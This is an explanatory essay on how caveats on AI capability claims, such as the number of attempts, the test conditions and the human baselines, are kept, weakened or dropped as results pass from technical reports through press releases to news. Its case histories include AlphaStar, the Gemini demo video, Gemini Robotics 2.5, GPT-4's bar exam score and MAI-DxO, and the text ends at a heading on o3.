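# What happens to the caveats of AI capability results between the lab and the public

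## What a caveat is, and the path a result takes to the public

Organisations that develop artificial intelligence (AI) often announce that a system has reached a milestone, such as beating a champion at a board game or setting a record score on an exam. The researchers usually know the limits of the result and write them down. For example, the system may have had hundreds of attempts, or tools that its human rivals lacked. Members of the public who hear about the result do not always hear about these limits.

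A caveat is a stated limit on what a result shows, such as the conditions under which researchers obtained it. Much of the evidence about caveats comes from health research. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a warning that vitamin D itself may not prevent bowel cancer, because people with high levels of it may simply be healthier. In AI, the typical caveat concerns the test. Many results are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare systems. The score depends on both the model and the test setup, meaning the tools, instructions and software that testers place around the model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that leaves out these conditions is really a claim about one testing configuration.

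In *Science in Action*, the sociologist Bruno Latour distinguishes two ways to present a claim, using the invented example that new Soviet missiles are accurate to 100 metres. A writer can treat the claim as settled and argue that the United States therefore needs a new weapon system, which Latour calls a positive modality. Another writer can lead the reader back to the source of the figure, which in this example is bar talk that the missiles are accurate to between 100 and 1,000 metres in ideal test conditions. Latour calls this a negative modality, and caveats belong in this category. They need not discredit a result, since examining its origins may also show that it is solid.

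### Six kinds of caveat

The caveats on AI results fall into six kinds:

- Restricted setting: the system dealt with simulated customers, who always cooperated.
- Special access or resources: the developers ran the model at its most expensive reasoning setting.
- Selection among many attempts: the system had 32 tries at each problem, and one success was enough.
- Unequal comparison with people: the system could consult reference works, and the people taking the same exam could not.
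- Low reliability: the system handled a refund correctly once and failed on the same request the next time.
- Human help: a mathematician chose which of the system's ideas to pursue.

The fourth kind of caveat concerns the human baseline, meaning the people researchers compare a system with and the conditions those people worked under. Comparisons between two AI systems can be just as lopsided, usually because one system had resources the other lacked.

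A short phrase can easily leave out the last kind of caveat. In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, Thais (2024) objects to the words "without human knowledge" in a 2017 paper on a Go-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, because people who understood the game had designed the system. The phrase is defensible if it means only that the system did not learn from human games, but a reader who sees it without context can't tell whether that is what it means.

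### How one system can have two scores

Selection among attempts has the largest effect on the numbers. Suppose a system solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.05 and k = 32, the chance of 32 straight failures is 0.95^32, or about 19%, so the chance of at least one success is about 81%. Given 100 problems of this difficulty, the system solves about 5 with one attempt at each and about 81 at least once with 32 attempts at each. "Solves 5%" and "solves 81%" therefore describe the same system, and a reader needs to know the number of attempts to interpret either figure.

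Whether the higher figure is useful depends on what happens to the failures. In this example 32 attempts at a problem contain 1.6 successes on average, so someone has to find them among some 30 wrong answers. For computer code, automatic tests can do the sorting. A customer service agent that cancels the wrong booking gets no such second chance. For that reason *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer service tasks, introduced a stricter measure, pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. The more familiar pass@k is the chance that at least one does. Two later studies measured both:

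| System and test | One attempt | At least one success | Success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, 500 programming tasks, 5 attempts | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, the same 500 tasks, 5 attempts | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 507 business tasks, 20 attempts | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

The programming figures come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). The business figures come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), whose tasks include refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims. The last row would equally support a headline that the system completes nine business tasks in ten or a headline that it can be trusted with one in ten.

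The formula holds for a single problem but can mislead when applied to an average success rate. If every programming task were equally hard for DeepSWE-preview, a 34.4% success rate would imply about an 88% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The measured figure is 52.9%, because the system solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. In the extreme case, a system that always solves 5 problems out of 100 and never solves the rest scores 5% however many attempts it gets. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) therefore applies the formula to each problem before taking the average. A reader who knows only one of the two scores cannot work out the other, so they depend on the developers to publish both.

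Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. If c of n attempts at a problem succeeded, the standard estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. This is the share of all possible groups of k attempts from the n that contain at least one success. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a system with no successes in n attempts may still have a real chance of succeeding.

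### The path from the laboratory to policy

Smith, Nevarez and Zhu (2020), in *Disseminating Research News in HCI*, describe science news as a pipeline that runs from research labs through communications departments, news services and newsrooms to the public. They interviewed 12 researchers in human-computer interaction but no journalists or press officers, so their evidence covers only the researchers' side. AI results follow a similar route, with a few more steps at the end.

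The path begins with the technical document, which is the paper, system card or evaluation report that gives a result's conditions in most detail. (A system card is the report that a lab publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, abilities and risks.) Researchers at the lab or at an outside evaluator write it, and they have more room than anyone who describes the result later. Their readers include experts who might refute them, and *Accommodating Science* (Fahnestock, 1986), a classic study of science writing, explains the hedges in research papers partly as protection against this. But researchers also have reason to make abstracts and introductions eye-catching, as *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of overstatement within machine-learning papers, points out.

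The lab then announces the result publicly, in a blog post, a press release or an executive's social media post. Communications staff and researchers typically write the announcement together, sometimes on a tight schedule. It has to be short and to impress customers and investors. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), notes that labs can choose from dozens of benchmarks and feature those on which their model does well.

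An editor usually writes the headline, and a dozen words leave little room for caveats. The reporter who writes the article has more space but often little time. Sumner and colleagues describe newsrooms where fewer staff must produce more copy and reporters routinely reuse press releases without independently checking the claims. Even a long interview may not help. One researcher told Smith and colleagues that 45 minutes of conversation can shrink to a one-sentence summary. Other researchers had seen coverage present a research prototype as a finished product, which drops a restricted-setting caveat. Other outlets then rewrite the first story, sometimes within minutes, and state as fact what the original reported as a possibility.

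Expert commentary can repair some of this. When the AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model's scores with year-old scores for OpenAI's GPT-4, and a footnote mentioned that Microsoft researchers had reported higher ones. Chan read the Microsoft team's code and found that they had tested a newer version of GPT-4, which beat Claude on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both. Chan still thought Claude was slightly better, based on personal use. Few commentators look so closely. They write for reputation and attention, often within hours, in blog posts with no word limit or in a single quoted sentence. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins*, the sociologist observes that scientific work looks more decisively perfect, or more decisively wrong, from further away. Outsiders can therefore trust a result too much or too little.

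A growing number of readers learn of the result from a chatbot's summary. The user or the product sets the summary's length, and the company that runs the chatbot has reason to keep answers short and direct. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), researchers altered the questions behind published papers and asked models how far existing work answered the new versions. When they changed two parts of a question, or moved it to a distant field, most of the models' claims that an existing paper nearly matched it were wrong. The models were then asked to check each paper separately. They rejected 120 of 138 such wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct claims about questions with only one change. Most of the overstatement therefore seems to arise when a model composes its answer, since the same model can usually spot the difference when asked to check.

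Forecasts and policy papers come at the end of the path. The analysts and officials who write them generally have more time than a reporter, but they need a number or a plain sentence to build on, which is what Latour's positive modalities supply. In a hypothetical case from Gringras and Salahshoor, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and ageing model, without tools or web search, and report in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A news story describes this as a failure of "AI", and clinical and regulatory documents then cite the claim. Here the lost caveat makes AI look worse than the evidence warrants, an error known as underclaiming.

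### Why claims grow along the way

The opposite error, overclaiming, is stating a result more strongly or more generally than the evidence allows. Overclaiming is sometimes dishonest. Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on an image-recognition benchmark in 2015. But Chan writes that exaggerated claims "are not necessarily the result of deliberate deception", because it is hard to know how well a model performs. Companies update their models without publishing new scores, so a rival's honest comparison can be out of date the day it appears.

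Thais looks for the causes in research culture and money. Developers test systems in tidy conditions that differ from real use, then describe a good score on a multiple-choice benchmark as language understanding. Investors expect quick returns, which rewards developers who talk up their work's novelty and play down its reliability problems. Press coverage and science fiction also influence how researchers describe what they have built. Thais argues from chosen examples and does not show how much each cause contributes.

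Another explanation does not require anyone to exaggerate deliberately. *The natural selection of bad science* traces persistent faults in research to incentives more than to misunderstanding, and *Open science and modified funding lotteries* describes the mechanism. If scientists who publish more get the jobs, and less careful methods allow more publications, then careless methods spread as successful scientists pass them on, even if no one changes their behaviour for strategic reasons. The same could happen to announcements if labs copy the style of the posts that draw the most attention. This would spread bold wording only if such wording draws more attention, an assumption that Sumner and colleagues set out to test with press releases.

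### What can happen to a caveat

At each step a writer can treat a caveat in several ways, and later research can make it outdated. Suppose a technical document reports that a system solved 81% of a set of problems at least once when given 32 attempts at each, and 5% when given a single attempt.

| Fate of the caveat | What a later reader finds |
|---|---|
| Kept | "Given 32 attempts at each problem, the system solved 81%." |
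| Moved to a less visible place | "The system solved 81%", with the number of attempts in a footnote |
| Weakened | "The system solved 81% after a few tries." |
| Dropped | "The system solved 81%." |
| Exaggerated | "The system cannot solve these problems and only makes lucky guesses." |
| Superseded | A newer system solves 81% on the first attempt. |

Real cases often combine two of these. In its announcement of GPT-4o, OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Chan found that this score relied on a prompt to reason step by step, and that the model scored 87.2% under the same conditions as its competitors. A caption disclosed the prompt but did not make clear that the other models were tested without it, so OpenAI had both moved the caveat and weakened it. A superseded caveat, by contrast, was true when the lab announced the result, but a stronger result later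 removed it. Repeating it as current also misleads readers.

### Comparing the wording, step by step

Researchers can trace what happens to a caveat by comparing the earliest full statement of the conditions, usually the technical document, with the wording at each later step. Fahnestock did this by hand, pairing papers in the journal *Science* with short versions in a popular magazine from the same publisher. One paper described a newly discovered bee that eats carrion. Its author wrote that the bees "appear to" dissolve flesh with a secretion, and that other observations suggested they pass the food on in the nest. The magazine reported both as fact and added that this was the only bee species unable to carry pollen, which the author had not claimed.

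*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) counted how often press releases and news stories exaggerated a paper's causal claims. It graded causal statements on a seven-point scale, on which "linked to cancer risk" ranks below "might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "increases cancer risk". A press release or news story exaggerated if its statement ranked higher than the paper's. Fahnestock warns that such scales can make the comparison seem more rigorous than it is, because the certainty of a sentence depends on context as well as wording, and experts do not take every polite hedge at face value.

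A more serious weakness is that the first document may itself overclaim, in which case a news story that repeats it faithfully counts as accurate. Sumner and colleagues acknowledge this and say their own figures are probably underestimates. The problem is common in AI research. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts in papers evaluating language models contain conclusions about "AI" in general, although the researchers tested only particular models. Oh (2026), in *Position*, examined claims of state-of-the-art performance across ten benchmarks. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the leader lacked at least one quality that readers would assume, such as a meaningfully large lead or a lead that held across most tasks.

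The method also cannot detect the loss of a caveat that nobody wrote down. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the researchers had switched the reasoning on. Later writers could not have passed on that condition from the other papers, so a comparison of wordings would show nothing missing.

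## Case histories: game matches and filmed demonstrations

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases. They all act at once, and each sees only the areas near their own units. On 24 January 2019 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, by five games to nil each. DeepMind wrote in the announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), that the matches took place "without any game restrictions". Further down, the post gives most of the conditions that critics soon called restrictions.

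### The conditions behind the ten wins

The game has three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, which differ so much that most professionals specialise in one. AlphaStar could play only as Protoss, against Protoss, on a single map called Catalyst. MaNa is a Protoss specialist, but TLO normally plays Zerg and had to switch to Protoss. DeepMind said that it chose a single race partly to save training time, and that the same training process would work for the others.

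DeepMind had trained a league of AlphaStar versions, known as agents, which first imitated human games and then played one another. The two professionals faced a different agent in each game, so a player who spotted a weakness in one could not play that agent again to exploit it.

AlphaStar also had a wider view. A human player sees one screenful of the map at a time and must move the camera to look elsewhere. The game software gave AlphaStar a list of all the units visible to its side anywhere on the map, along with their properties. Areas its units could not see stayed hidden.

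After the ten games, DeepMind trained another version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera as people do. MaNa beat it in a live game on the day of the announcement. The loss is weak evidence that the earlier agents won because of their full view of the map, since the camera version played only once and had trained for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. In DeepMind's internal ratings, it was almost as strong as a version with the full view.

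DeepMind's phrase "without any game restrictions" is defensible as a contrast with earlier StarCraft programs, which had relied on simplified maps or altered rules, and DeepMind drew that contrast in its next paragraph. But many readers would take the phrase to mean that AlphaStar could play any normal match, or that both sides played on equal terms, and neither was true.

### From DeepMind's post to the news

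Some outlets repeated DeepMind's phrase "without any game restrictions" without attributing it. SiliconANGLE's *With new AlphaStar system, DeepMind racks up another AI first* (2019) used it in describing AlphaStar as the first AI to beat a professional-level player. Stokel-Walker (2019), in *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II*, opened by claiming that AI now had the better of humans at the game. CDRinfo's *DeepMind AI Beats Professional StarCraft II Players* (2019) called AlphaStar's two opponents two of the world's best players, then gave their world rankings as 44th and 13th.

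Fortune's *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) left out more. It reported that the professionals had won one game in eleven, but did not mention the single map, the single race, the wider view or the dispute over speed. It also omitted that MaNa's win came against a different version of AlphaStar. That omission makes the program look weaker than it was, since the version with the full view had won all ten of its games. Months later, Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* still described the win as a blow struck for humankind.

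Specialist outlets kept more of the conditions. *Forget chess and Go* (2019), on the hardware site Notebookcheck, mentioned the single map and single race and called them "game restrictions", which DeepMind had said were absent. COGconnected's *A Well-Trained AI Took on StarCraft II Pros* explained the changing agents and the view of the whole map. However, Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* wrongly told readers that AlphaStar played the same version of the game they could start up at home. A news passage reproduced in Super Punch's *Google's "DeepMind AI AlphaStar goes 10-1 against top 'StarCraft II' pros"* (2019) describes a slightly outdated version designed for AI research.

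The game developer Shamus Young made the fullest objection in The Escapist's *AI Hasn’t Really Mastered StarCraft II*. Young argued that the match conditions together removed the main human advantage, the ability to adapt, because a single map favours memorised tactics and a new opponent in every game prevents learning. Young compared the result to a child beating Serena Williams at tennis when Williams has to wear skis and the child is really five children. That would still be impressive, but the headline would mislead. Young admired the work and mainly criticised people who said AlphaStar had "solved" the game.

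These articles are too few to show how often each kind of outlet dropped a caveat, but they do show that anyone who read DeepMind's post to the end could find the caveats. Games journalists also had the advantage of knowing that a view of the whole map would count as cheating for a human player.

### Was AlphaStar simply faster?

The caveat about speed was harder to find and to judge. StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute. DeepMind said AlphaStar averaged about 280, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. It concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking, quicker reactions or its special view. The passage in Super Punch likewise says that AlphaStar "took its time" and made smarter decisions.

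On 29 January, five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified in a graph's caption that TLO's figure was high because of rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. The clarification bears directly on the post's conclusion, but readers who skip the caption will miss it.

In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) examined recordings of the games for AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress. In the second game against MaNa, the human player's fastest five seconds reached a rate of 615 actions per minute, compared with 495 for AlphaStar. But MaNa hit this peak early in the game by flicking between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar hit its peak in the battle that probably won the game, when most of its actions were precisely timed combat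 commands. Adding pointless clicks in a game against the built-in computer opponent raised Korzekwa's own average from 50 to 130 actions per minute, and the game went about as well as before.

Korzekwa therefore measured bursts in combat, using the five games against MaNa and 15 recordings of matches between professionals. The humans typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat. After excluding irrelevant commands, Korzekwa could not say with confidence that any of them exceeded 400 to 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 for five seconds on 14 occasions, and more than 500 for longer than five seconds on six occasions. In every game it won against MaNa, it had a burst of nearly 500 or more, while one professional won a match with a combat peak of 215.

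Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but thought this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. The measurements are also limited because Korzekwa, who is not an expert player, judged by eye which moments counted as combat. The software also seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which is a large error when each measurement covers only five seconds.

Better measurements would not settle what a fair match is. AlphaStar does not have to aim a mouse or press keys. Its designers could limit it to the speed of the fastest professional or of an average one, and The Escapist saw no clear way to choose. A high limit lets the program win on reflexes, but lowering it handicaps the program to make human players look better. Limiting average speed is not enough because the program can save its actions for a battle, and to limit bursts, someone has to decide which human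 clicks are useful. People also use actions to move the camera, so a wider view is partly a speed advantage.

In early 2019 Korzekwa surveyed friends, colleagues and members of an online group about AlphaStar's wins over MaNa, and received 20 usable answers. On average, respondents rated AlphaStar's peak speed and its camera as the most important factors in the wins, and the choice of map and player as the least important. If they were right, a reporter with room for one caveat should have mentioned speed or the camera rather than the use of a single map.

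### The October 2019 version

That summer, players on the game's European servers could opt in to playing AlphaStar, without knowing which opponent it was. DeepMind reported the results on 30 October in *Nature* and in a second post, also titled DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019). The new version removed most of the January caveats.

| Condition | January 2019 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
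| Maps | One | Those used in ordinary online play |
| View | Everything visible to its side, at once | One camera view at a time |
| Speed | Bursts faster than either professional's | At most 22 agent actions in 5 seconds |
| Agents | A different one in each game | One neural network for each race |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Online players who had opted in |
| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | Ranked above 99.8% of active players |

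DeepMind again wrote that AlphaStar had succeeded "without any game restrictions", and now called the January program "a preliminary version". It had used the same phrase for two very different sets of conditions within a year, so readers could not tell from the phrase that the conditions had changed.

The new speed limit applies to agent actions, and one agent action can select a unit, choose an ability and pick a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The cap would allow up to 66 counted actions in five seconds, or 792 per minute, which is more than the January bursts. In practice AlphaStar seems to have been much slower. Korzekwa looked at recordings from players who believed they had faced it that summer and found peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, which did not occur in combat. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, said in Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke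 to Google about their AI* that further limits applied over longer periods.

In the same article TLO, who had advised DeepMind on the limits, said AlphaStar's style before them had been "a little bit degenerate", favouring one unit and often ending the game with a single, perfectly executed attack. Afterwards, he said, it explored more varied strategies. His account supports the critics of the January matches, and as an adviser to the project he had little reason to belittle it.

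Some caveats remained. AlphaStar still received numerical data where people look at a picture, although Vinyals said a human camera view would in principle provide the same information. TLO thought the numerical data might help it tell that 32 units outnumbered 31, but considered such cases marginal. In a 2016 survey of forecasts, AI Impacts had set the condition that the program see only the video image, and neither version met it.

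AlphaStar was also not the best player in the world. *Scientific American* reprinted *Nature*'s own news story under the headline *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. The headline leaves open whether AlphaStar could beat the best players, but the line beneath it narrows the claim to "all but the very best humans". The article puts AlphaStar in the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players, or roughly the top 135. It won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking opponents. One AI researcher quoted in the article called it essentially superhuman, while another, Dave Churchill, said it was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level" and remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen.

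The anonymous trial was not perfectly blind either. After 50 games, some players noticed three accounts that had each played the same number of games over a similar period. They watched the recordings and saw actions that would be very difficult for a person. DeepMind then began switching accounts. DeepMind considers the StarCraft challenge complete, so it left the caveat about world champions in place.

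### OpenAI Five, a robot hand and the Gemini video

OpenAI Five was a system built by OpenAI to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls a "hero" with particular abilities. In 2018 it lost to professionals at what Rock Paper Shotgun called a "cutback version" of the game. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to nil. Dota 2 had more than 100 heroes at the time, and the match allowed 17. OpenAI Five then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public under similar limits. OpenAI ended the project without a match that used the full set of heroes, so the claim that OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2 still needs the caveat that the choice of heroes was restricted.

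In October 2019 OpenAI released a video of a robot hand solving a Rubik's cube. The accompanying post gave a success rate of 60% for scrambles that take 15 rotations to undo, and 20% for the hardest scrambles, which take 26. A video of one successful attempt cannot convey either figure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the word "solving". OpenAI's neural networks had learned to handle the cube, but a conventional program, Kociemba's algorithm, worked out which faces to turn. Marcus argued that most readers would think the networks had learned the puzzle itself. OpenAI held that perception and dexterity were the difficult part and the point of the research. Its post does name the algorithm, though the title could still lead readers to overlook this. OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team by 2021 without publishing a more reliable version.

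In December 2023, Google released a video that showed its new Gemini model apparently watching a person's hands and talking about what they did. The description under the video disclosed that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers. It did not explain that the model had worked from still images and typed prompts, which Google confirmed to Bloomberg after the launch. Including a success rate would not have corrected that omission. In one scene, the model appears to recognise rock, paper, scissors from the gestures alone. A separate Google post for developers shows that the model received pictures of all three gestures together, with a typed hint that it was a game.

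Vinyals, who by then helped lead the Gemini project, replied that the prompts and answers were real, and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. The answers may well have been real, but the video misrepresented how the model got its information. In May 2024 Google demonstrated an assistant that responded to live video, and by 2025 people could talk to Gemini about what their phone's camera was showing, so the caveat about the 2023 video is now out of date as a claim about what AI cannot do.

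### A robot on a Mercedes-Benz production line

A more recent demonstration took place in working car factories. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) described it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The most widely repeated figure was a 96% success rate on Mercedes-Benz production lines.

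The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) described the conditions in detail in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*. Apollo 2 humanoid robots, made by the American company Apptronik, worked in plants at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany. Their only task was to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and place them in matching containers. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands while a second model kept track of the workflow. The article describes the project as a proof of concept and notes that Google DeepMind had not disclosed the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line.

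Without the number of trials, a reader cannot tell how precise the 96% is. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to 99% for 24 successes in 25 attempts, and from about 95% to 97% for 960 in 1,000. The robot's reliability also depends on what counts as a success. If a container needs ten brackets and the robot places each one correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, it would fill the whole container without a mistake only about 66% of the time (0.96^10). If 96% is the rate for whole containers, the robot is far more reliable.

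Headlines kept different parts of this caveat. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) kept the word "tests" but not the task. OKpolítico's *Robots Apollo 2 logran 96% de éxito en plantas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), from Mexico, kept neither and could describe robots already at work throughout the factories. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) included both in its summary with the words "pick-and-pack pilot", so the caveat can fit in two or three words.

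A headline can also mislead without the number. The Slovenian magazine Monitor's headline, *Googlova umetna inteligenca v Mercedesovih tovarnah razvršča avtomobilske dele* (2026), says in the present tense that Google's AI sorts car parts in Mercedes factories, which sounds like routine use. The article says that the companies tested the robots there, and names the brackets. Abel's *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) told Argentine readers near the top that the model was not available to the public.

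The most serious error appeared in an AI-generated summary. Google DeepMind had also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box, and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than those of its earlier model. 凤凰网 identifies these as laboratory results. The headline of Le Fil Robotique's *Gemini Robotics 2.5 de Google atteint 96 % lors d'un essai* (2026) merges the two evaluations, so that the model reaches 96% in a factory trial "on 200 tasks". The French site labels the article as an AI summary of a single source, published without prior human review. The opening paragraph correctly attributes the 96% to a proof of concept in a factory, but the error is in the headline, which is the part most people see.

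The lab results for individual tasks show how far the merged headline was from the truth. A second article on the Chinese site 凤凰网, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), lists three. The model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93% of attempts, up from zero for the earlier model. It took down a hanging mug and put it on a table in 75%, up from 29%, and brushed rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, up from zero. These are large improvements, but two of the three rates are well below 96%. The article also quotes an online commenter who said the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

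Coverage of the previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, shows that reporters can put such limits near the top. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* said in its opening summary that, by Google DeepMind's own figures, the robots were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reproduced some of those figures. A robot with a five-fingered hand succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

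Readers may also compare a bare percentage with results from very different tests. Suppose a general-purpose language model controlled a simulated humanoid in ten different tasks and succeeded 60% of the time. Google's system would look like the better robot controller at 96%, although that figure comes from specialised models that repeated a single task on real hardware. The 60% could even be the more surprising result, since the language model would not have been built to control robots.

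## Case histories: exam and benchmark scores

A writer can copy an exam or benchmark score exactly and still give readers the wrong idea of who the system's rivals were, what help it had or how the testers ran the test. This risk may be easy to miss because a number seems harder to distort than a match or a filmed demonstration.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score in about the top 10% of test takers. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored in about the bottom 10%. In its technical report, OpenAI listed GPT-4's score as 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most states use, or roughly the 90th percentile.

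A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it depends on who is in the group. Most law graduates first take the bar exam in July, and many of those who fail try again in February, when repeat takers make up a much larger share of the group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score beats 95% of repeat takers and 60% of first-time takers. If 80% of the group are repeat takers, the score beats 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60% = 88% of the group. If only 20% are repeat takers, it beats 67%.

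Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, found that this had happened to GPT-4. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Martínez could get close to the 90th percentile by using February results from Illinois. Other groups gave much lower figures:

| Comparison group | Percentile, whole exam | Percentile, essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | – |
| July candidates | Below 69th | About 48th |
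| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

The last two rows are estimates based on official data and several statistical assumptions. Martínez also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but doubted its essay score, because the graders had not used the examiners' official guidelines. If the essay grades were too generous, all the percentiles are too high.

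The claim that GPT-4 passed the bar exam is better supported than the claim that it scored in the top 10%. The researchers who ran the exam for OpenAI noted that its score was well above the pass mark in every state that uses the test. Unlike a percentile, a pass doesn't depend on which test-takers GPT-4 is compared with.

OpenAI had not said which test takers it meant, so journalists had no caveat to drop. A reporter who checked the announcement against the technical report would have found the same percentile in both. Martínez's correction appeared a year later, and Live Science's headline about it also omitted the comparison group. The headline said that GPT-4 had not even broken the 70th percentile, which is true when the model is compared with July candidates but, like the original figure, depends on the comparison group.

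### Microsoft's diagnostic system and the doctors without books

On 30 June 2025 Microsoft announced that its system MAI-DxO had correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult medical cases, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. The technical document, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025), describes an evaluation based on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In each case, the physician or AI system saw a short summary, then asked questions and ordered tests, each of which had a price. A language model with the full case file released only the information they requested. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes a language model play a panel of doctors, who suggest diagnoses, challenge one another and watch the cost.

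| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 20% | About $3,000 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 79% | About $7,900 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 | 80% | About $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | About $7,200 |

The table shows that o3 was already far ahead of the physicians without Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, which mainly made the diagnoses cheaper. A headline about the 85% leads readers to credit MAI-DxO with an advantage that came mostly from o3.

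The physicians worked under unusual limits. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or other references, and they could not ask a colleague. All of them were generalists, though the journal chooses cases that would usually go to specialists. Some restriction made sense, since the cases are published and a web search might turn up the answer. The models may also have read the journal during training, so Microsoft checked the results on the 56 most recent cases, many of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and gave the physicians cases from this group.

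Microsoft's announcement disclosed that the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools, and said this allowed a fair comparison with "raw human performance". The condition appears near the end, long after the claim about a rate four times higher. News articles included it more often than their headlines did. The Guardian mentioned the missing colleagues and textbooks in the same sentence as the physicians' score. Wired reported the condition through an outside expert, David Sontag of MIT, who advised caution because doctors would not normally work this way. But Wired's headline said that Microsoft's system "diagnosed patients" more accurately than doctors, although the test used case reports and involved no patients. Time's headline said simply that the AI was better than doctors at diagnosing disease.

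*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, helps to show how much the ban on references mattered. In it, 20 clinicians read 302 cases from the same journal series and could list up to ten possible diagnoses for each. Their lists included the correct answer 36% of the time when they worked unaided and 44% when they could use search engines and standard references. The language model alone scored 59%. If references had helped Microsoft's physicians by a similar proportion, their score would have risen from 20% to about 25%. The ban therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap, although the two tests differ too much for a precise correction, since Google's clinicians saw the whole case at once. Microsoft's choice of generalists may explain more.

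In a later study, *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (2025), o3 also outperformed a baseline of 20 physicians and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 recent cases from the series. An earlier trial in *JAMA Network Open* used more ordinary cases and let doctors use their usual references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than they did, a real advantage but far less than a factor of four. The factor of four therefore depends heavily on the choice of very rare and difficult cases. It also doesn't measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a disease in a healthy person, because everyone in these case reports was ill.

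### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

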